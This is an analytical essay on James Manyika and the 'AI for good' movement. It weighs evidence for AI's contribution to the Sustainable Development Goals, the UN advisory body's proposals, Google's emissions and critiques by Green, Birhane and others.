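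Losses were 32 percent lower with the algorithm than with no calls, and 28 percent lower than with rotation. Summaries of the trial sometimes give the 32 percent figure as the gain over rotation. If the algorithm were no better than rotation, a gap as large as 28 percent would turn up about one time in ten, so the evidence for the algorithm alone is weaker than the evidence for the algorithm and the phone calls together. But rotation reduced losses by only 5 percent, which fits the idea that it matters a great deal whom staff call.

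Listening more is useful only if it changes what mothers know or do. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Dasgupta and colleagues found that women in the AI-scheduled programme were more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth and understood key health topics better. These are steps towards better health, but they do not show a fall in deaths or illnesses. The 2024 brief also credits ARMMAN with a 25 percent rise in women taking iron and folic acid tablets for at least 90 days. That figure seems to measure the effect of the recorded messages as a whole, which ARMMAN was sending years before it had the algorithm.

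### The UN advisory body

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations report published in September 2024, contains the fullest statement of the idea that governments must share AI's benefits. It is the final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body, a group of 39 experts that Manyika co-chaired from 2023 to 2024 with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister for AI. The report lists public health, farming, energy and science among the areas where AI could advance the SDGs, and warns that without governance the benefits could stay with a handful of states, companies and individuals.

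To estimate the size of those benefits, the body relied partly on a survey of more than 120 experts from 38 countries, who expected more from AI in richer countries than in poorer ones. Experts' expectations are useful for planning, but they can't settle whether AI has advanced the goals so far. The evidence for inequality was firmer. None of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country.

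Three of the body's seven recommendations concerned development, and each answers an obstacle from the 2018 report:

- **A capacity development network** would link training centres around the world and give researchers and officials access to expertise, data and computing. It mainly addresses the shortage of talent.
- **A global fund for AI** would collect money and donated resources for countries that can't afford their own. It would pay for shared computing, datasets and models, including ones built for the SDGs. It mainly addresses computing power, which the 2018 report had ranked among the shrinking barriers.
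- **A global AI data framework** would set common principles for training data and encourage arrangements such as data trusts, in which an independent body manages data on behalf of the people it describes. It answers the problem of data that exists but that owners won't or can't release.

None of the three deals squarely with the last mile, although the network could train some of the people who do that work.

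Governments moved faster on the body's proposals for discussing AI than on those that cost money. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted days after the report, they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. That resolution did not set up the network or the fund. The Compact asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, only for options for financing the fund voluntarily, and he was still asking for the money in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion. The question of data went to a UN working group on data governance in general, which has until the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026 to report. The group can draft principles, but phone companies and hospitals have no new duty to share useful records.

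### Manyika's statements in 2026

Manyika's fullest statement of 2026 is the February essay he wrote with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, before an AI summit in India. They argue that AI is already speeding up science and that more scientists need access to it. More than 3 million researchers have used the AlphaFold database, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. Clinics have used a Google model in 600,000 screenings for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and partners in India and Thailand plan at least 6 million more over ten years.

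These numbers are better than those in the 2018 report because they measure what people have done, not how many people might one day benefit. But Manyika and Hassabis don't report outcomes, such as how many of the people screened had the disease, received treatment and kept their sight.

The essay discusses hunger, disease and disasters but never mentions the SDGs. Google's giving has moved in a similar direction. Johnson (2026), in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, announced $36 million in October under the name "AI for Science", whereas the 2022 programme had the goals in its title. The new grants are for health and climate work, so the aims overlap, but a laboratory discovery may not bring any country closer to a 2030 target. The shift may be sensible with so little time left, since new drugs and crops take years to reach people and are worth developing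 whether or not they meet the deadline.

In September Manyika returned to the question of who benefits from AI in *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026), whose summary reads "The true measure of AI is who it helps." A week later he said at a Semafor event that the Global South was "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that he attributed this to different perceptions of how AI can benefit society. His examples included tuberculosis diagnosis in Zambia and India and a system that reportedly forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 83 percent accuracy. Because outbreaks are rare, a forecast of "no outbreak" would be right nearly everywhere on nearly every day, so the 83 percent figure means little without the number of outbreaks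 missed and false alarms raised.

The clearest change is in how he talks about danger. The 2018 report dealt with risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and in 2022 he thought people dwelt on the downsides too much. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes an October 2026 Bloomberg interview in which he said that "the dangers have always been real" and that any risk of an existential crisis has to be taken seriously. He called for regulation and said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to manage the risks. With Hassabis and Shane Legg, he signed the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind set up to study artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Manyika now expects systems much more powerful than the tools in the 2018 report, and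 the plan for sharing them with poorer countries still relies mostly on partnerships and voluntary funding.

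## Objections to the phrase "AI for good" and the replies

Like Manyika, many companies, charities, universities and UN agencies use the language of "AI for good". An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good. Most critics of the phrase write about this wider movement rather than Manyika, so their objections apply to him and the 2018 report to varying degrees.

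### Who decides what is good?

One objection is to the word "good" itself. In *"Good" isn't good enough*, a paper for a workshop of AI researchers, Green (2019) argued that computer scientists rarely discuss what "good" means and rely on vague notions of which parts of society are good or bad. Green was criticising computer science, not McKinsey or Manyika.

According to a 2019 critique in VentureBeat, Facebook, Microsoft and Google, which Manyika later joined, never justified calling their projects good, as if working on health, energy or criminal justice were enough. One of its examples was a center at the University of Southern California, where researchers also built the anti-poaching drone system. Some of the center's other projects were meant to allocate anti-terrorism resources in Los Angeles and identify which crimes there were gang-related, and whether those are good depends a lot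 on what one thinks of the police.

The 2018 report offers a partial answer by tying its use cases to the SDGs. Every UN member state agreed to those goals, and their 169 targets are much more specific than the word "good". But the goals mostly describe ends, and people can still object to the means.

One use case in the library was reading pupils' emotions to measure their engagement in class. Although this serves an educational aim, the European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that such systems work reliably across people, cultures and situations, and worried about the imbalance of power in schools and workplaces.

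In *AI for the Common Good?!*, published a month before the 2018 report, Berendt (2018) proposed catching this sort of issue by asking what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what the important side effects are. In the classroom case, the problem might be bored pupils, but it might also be dull lessons or hungry children. The school or the software company defines it, not the pupils. The teacher can't tell from a low engagement score what to change. Children who know that a camera is grading their faces may learn to look attentive.

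The usual reply is that the field now has published criteria. *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, lists seven factors, including consent, fairness, explanations suited to the people affected, and starting small with claims that testing could disprove. Tomašev and colleagues (2020) offered ten guidelines, including clear goals, long partnerships with experts in the problem, and a willingness to use simple solutions. The classroom system would have trouble meeting the consent criterion, since a pupil can't easily leave the room, and a small trial might well have shown that it misreads faces.

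These criteria are useful but voluntary, and they help more with improving a project than with deciding whether it should exist. A year after both lists appeared, Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Ethical AI for Social Good*, still found "only a rudimentary grasp" of what makes AI socially beneficial.

Green's objection applies to the 2018 library. Manyika and his co-authors discussed bias, privacy and misuse elsewhere in the report, but they counted use cases without requiring them to pass a test on any of these. The objection has much less force against the many use cases whose purpose is hardly in dispute, such as removing lead pipes, which people can support without a theory of the good.

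### Counting help and leaving out harm

A library of helpful uses doesn't record harms, even though the same technology can both advance a goal and set it back. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) looked for published evidence linking AI to progress or setbacks on each of the 169 targets. They found that AI might help with 134 targets (79 percent) and hinder 59 (35 percent).

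Those numbers add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. Ending extreme poverty is one of them. Satellite images can show where the poorest people live, but AI may also raise the qualifications that employers ask for.

The ten authors acted as the experts. One or more of them searched the literature on each goal, a colleague who had not joined that search challenged the findings, and they discussed them until they agreed. A single published study was enough to link AI to a target, and a laboratory result could count. The 134 targets are therefore those for which at least one published study gives reason to think AI could help in some way. Neither that count nor the count of 59 targets that AI could harm measures the size of the effect.

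The totals also depend on who is looking and when. In Vinuesa and colleagues' 2019 preprint, the counts were 128 and 58.

To allow for weak evidence, the researchers gave each study a weight:

- 1 for strong data and methods with results that could apply more widely
- 0.75 for data that applied only to a limited setting
- 0.5 for anecdotal evidence
- 0.25 for theory or speculation

Each target then received the highest weight found for help and the highest found for harm. This lowered the figure for help from 79 to 71 percent and that for harm from 35 to 23 percent. Dividing the weighted figures by the unweighted ones gives an average weight of about 0.9 for the best evidence of help and about 0.66 for that of harm.

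There is less evidence of harm, which could be because there is less harm or because fewer people have looked for it. Vinuesa and colleagues suspected that the second explanation plays a part. People who build AI have an interest in publishing good results, and harms can take years to appear.

The balance also varies a lot between goals. ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2024), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, gives the study's unweighted results goal by goal. These are the first four:

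| Goal | Targets AI might help | Targets AI might hinder |
|---|---|---|
| No poverty (Goal 1) | 100% | 86% |
| Zero hunger (Goal 2) | 75% | 25% |
| Good health (Goal 3) | 69% | 8% |
| Quality education (Goal 4) | 100% | 70% |

Health, which had the most use cases in McKinsey's library, looks fairly safe here. Poverty and education look much more mixed, which McKinsey's chart could not have shown. (For poverty, weighting the evidence halves the figure for harm, to 43 percent.)

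A newer review suggests the gap in the evidence remains. In *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 131 studies and found 342 mentions of AI uses that individuals choose for themselves, such as health apps and learning tools. The studies had no information about the impact of 221 of them. The rest averaged 1.02 on a scale from −3 to +3, which the researchers call slightly positive. None had a direct link to the poverty goal. Peace, justice and strong institutions (Goal 16) averaged −0.21, mainly because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots, although it had the second-largest number of use cases in the 2018 report.

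The scores are rough. One researcher assigned them from each paper's text, and colleagues then discussed them. The review also left out systems that governments and other institutions deploy, which make up much of McKinsey's library.

### Where "80 percent" comes from

On 21 September 2024, at a UN event in New York, Manyika said that ITU had "just done some phenomenal work" on the goals. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), he said that "something like 134" of the 169 targets could benefit from AI, but he did not mention the 59 that AI may inhibit.

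Manyika's number exactly matches the one in Vinuesa and colleagues' study. ITU's report, published the following month, credited that study and gave the shares for both help and harm. Manyika's figure therefore almost certainly comes from that study by way of ITU, and the figure for harm was omitted along the way.

Others have since stretched the claim. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* reported that, according to the research Manyika cited, most of the goals "could be achieved with help from AI". This is a much stronger claim than that AI could help with most of the targets. The NonProfit Times' *85% Of United Nations' Sustainable Goals Not Being Met* credits the figure of 134 targets to a UN department and cites it alongside McKinsey's 600 use cases, again without mentioning the harms.

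The United Nations makes a similar claim on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, where it says AI could speed up "nearly 80%" of the SDGs. It cites no source, but the figure probably comes from the finding about 79 percent of the targets. If so, the UN has confused targets with goals and left out the harm. Vinuesa and colleagues found possible benefits and possible harms for all 17 goals.

(Manyika has also used a different 80 percent. In a Fortune article, Manyika (2024) wrote that the world was off track on more than 80 percent of the goals.)

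In the same discussion, Manyika said that AI carried many risks, and he stressed that poorer countries also worry about missing out. Alondra Nelson, a fellow member of the UN advisory body, then offered "a slight push back", saying that people in those countries had also raised concerns about the climate, the mining of minerals and the labor behind training data.

The objection about harm applies to both the 2018 report and Manyika, but it is easy to address by quoting the 59 targets that AI may inhibit alongside the 134 it may enable.

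### Google's emissions

In 2020, Vinuesa and colleagues found no strong evidence that AI was setting back any of the environmental targets. Google's figures now provide some of the evidence they lacked. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions all reached records in 2025. Electricity demand rose 37 percent in a year, the largest increase in Google's history, according to Trellis, a sustainability news site.

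Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports that Google's emissions rose 16 percent. On the measure the company uses for its climate target, they rose 18 percent. ESG Dive, a trade publication, reports that emissions were 81 percent above the 2019 baseline, while Google's target is to halve them from that baseline by 2030. To meet the target, the company would have to cut emissions by 72 percent from their 2025 level in five years.

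Google has several replies. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reports that emissions from Google's operations and purchased electricity fell by 2 percent despite the extra demand, largely because the company buys so much clean energy. The growth came from its supply chain, which includes making servers and building data centers. Google also estimates that its footprint would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and efficiency work.

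Google's boldest reply is its estimate, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, that nine of its products helped individuals, cities and partners cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, roughly three times what Google itself emitted. But the estimate depends on what people would have done without those products, which nobody can observe. The reductions also come from nine particular products, which Google could offer without building every data center it has planned.

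The emissions are a fair objection to Manyika's optimism as a Google executive, but a weak one to most of the 2018 library. The model used to rank Flint's pipes was small, as is the one used to choose which mothers in India to phone. Both need far less computing power than a leading chatbot.

### Can an algorithm replace politics?

Green also complained that computer scientists behave like a "greedy algorithm", which takes whatever step looks best at the moment and can end up far from the best overall result. In the same way, a string of small technical improvements may leave a bad institution in place, or make it work more smoothly.

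Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, makes a similar case about welfare. According to Digital Watch's summary of her 2025 keynote, she argued that algorithms for allocating benefits harm marginalised people wherever governments use them, even when developers follow best practice. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that most AI in social services exists to punish people. Governments get tools to catch welfare cheats and predict who will reoffend, she said, but nobody builds tools to help former prisoners settle back into society or to catch rich tax evaders. The 2018 library did include finding tax fraud, though that doesn't mean any government has used such a tool against the rich.

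Togo's emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic are the best counterexample, because the government used an algorithm to choose whom to pay rather than whom to punish. Aiken and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 2022. They surveyed people about their living standards and trained a model to identify poverty from patterns in phone records. The government picked the 100 poorest districts partly from satellite data, then used the model to find the poorest phone subscribers in them.

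The researchers measured exclusion errors, or poor people who should have received money but didn't. Their method made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government was considering, such as paying people in the poorest areas. It would have made 9 to 35 percent more than a method based on a complete register of households and their circumstances, but Togo had no such register. The researchers' method also could not find people without phones, and others missed out because they never heard of the programme or did not manage to sign up.

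Almost everything around the model depended on political decisions. The government chose to pay people, ran the payment system and used its voter rolls to identify recipients. It also got the phone companies to share their records. The charity GiveDirectly paid for this phase. The comparison with a register also supports Green's point, because a state that had spent years building one would have missed fewer poor people than the algorithm did. But a government can't build a register during a pandemic, and for people who needed money that year, the algorithm was better than the other options available.

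This objection applies to one part of the 2018 report's method. The report found some of its use cases by starting from a list of AI capabilities and looking for problems to match, which is close to what Green describes. But the first question on its checklist for organisations was whether a problem needed AI at all. In Flint, politics and the algorithm both played a part. It took a lawsuit to bring the model back, and crews then used its predictions to decide where to dig.

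### Whom does the label serve?

Birhane's sharpest criticism is that companies use "AI for social good" as a shield, pointing to their work on health or the climate while they sell technology to armies and authoritarian governments. Her experience at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva lent further support to this criticism.

Birhane told Goudarzi that on the morning of her keynote in July 2025, organisers went through her slides one by one and asked for changes. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally downloaded data. She refused to remove a slide that read "no AI for war crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that those five would not stand out. She kept the slide and gave the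 talk.

This is Birhane's account, but the organiser, ITU, has not denied demanding cuts. According to a note to the Coda version of Birhane's essay, ITU responded that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views.

The dispute shows how an event about doing good can end up protecting the companies that take part in it, though it does not involve Manyika, and he doesn't run the summit. ITU also works directly with Google on a programme that trains students and teachers in AI and robotics, according to a speech by ITU's head. The summit dispute resembles Google's dispute with its own ethics researchers over a critical paper. When Manyika discussed that earlier dispute in 2022, he focused mostly on how the company had handled it.

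Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, makes a related argument about aid. In *Technocolonialism* (2024), Madianou argues that digital technology in humanitarian work revives colonial relationships of dependency. Companies and aid agencies test new systems on refugees and other people who are in no position to refuse, and the companies benefit from the data and experience. Madianou is also criticizing a whole sector rather than one executive.

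McKinsey's own research gives some support to the worry about dependence. According to McKinsey, countries that lead in AI could raise their economic benefits by 20 to 25 percent, while less well-equipped countries, many of them poor, might manage only 5 to 15 percent. Artigas and Manyika (2024) made a political version of the same point in *Unlocking AI's potential to achieve SDGs*, which reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of the major international AI governance efforts that the UN advisory body sampled outside the UN. Only seven countries had taken part in all of them.

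One reply is that people in poorer countries are building AI themselves. ITU's report describes open training data in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, which any developer can use. Israel Adegoke, an individual developer, won a competition run by ITU and the data-science platform Zindi with a language model for health questionnaires. Projects like these fit Birhane's own proposal fairly well, since she thinks small models might do some good if communities control them.

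Doing the work locally doesn't by itself give local people control over it, however. In 2022 Manyika described a team in Ghana that was working on detecting locust outbreaks, but the team belonged to Google. Penda's clinics in Kenya decide how to use AI Consult, yet it runs on a language model owned by OpenAI, which could raise the model's price or withdraw it.

The other reply is that companies have the money, engineers and computers, and that refusing their help would leave many projects unbuilt. At the UN, Manyika argued that some places offer no commercial opportunity, so governments, charities and researchers must also take part. But public money is scarce. Semafor's *Global South risks becoming victim to 'AI divide'* reports an estimate that the advisory body's proposed global fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. Governments have not provided this money, and even the lower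 figure is 14 times Google's whole $25 million pledge.

Of the four objections, this one applies most directly to Manyika, because he speaks for a company that gains from the partnerships he recommends. That justifies examining the terms of each partnership closely, but not rejecting them all. Google already requires grantees in its programme for the Sustainable Development Goals to make their work open source, so another organisation could take over the code. A charity that rents a model needs similar protection, such as the right to take its data to another supplier.
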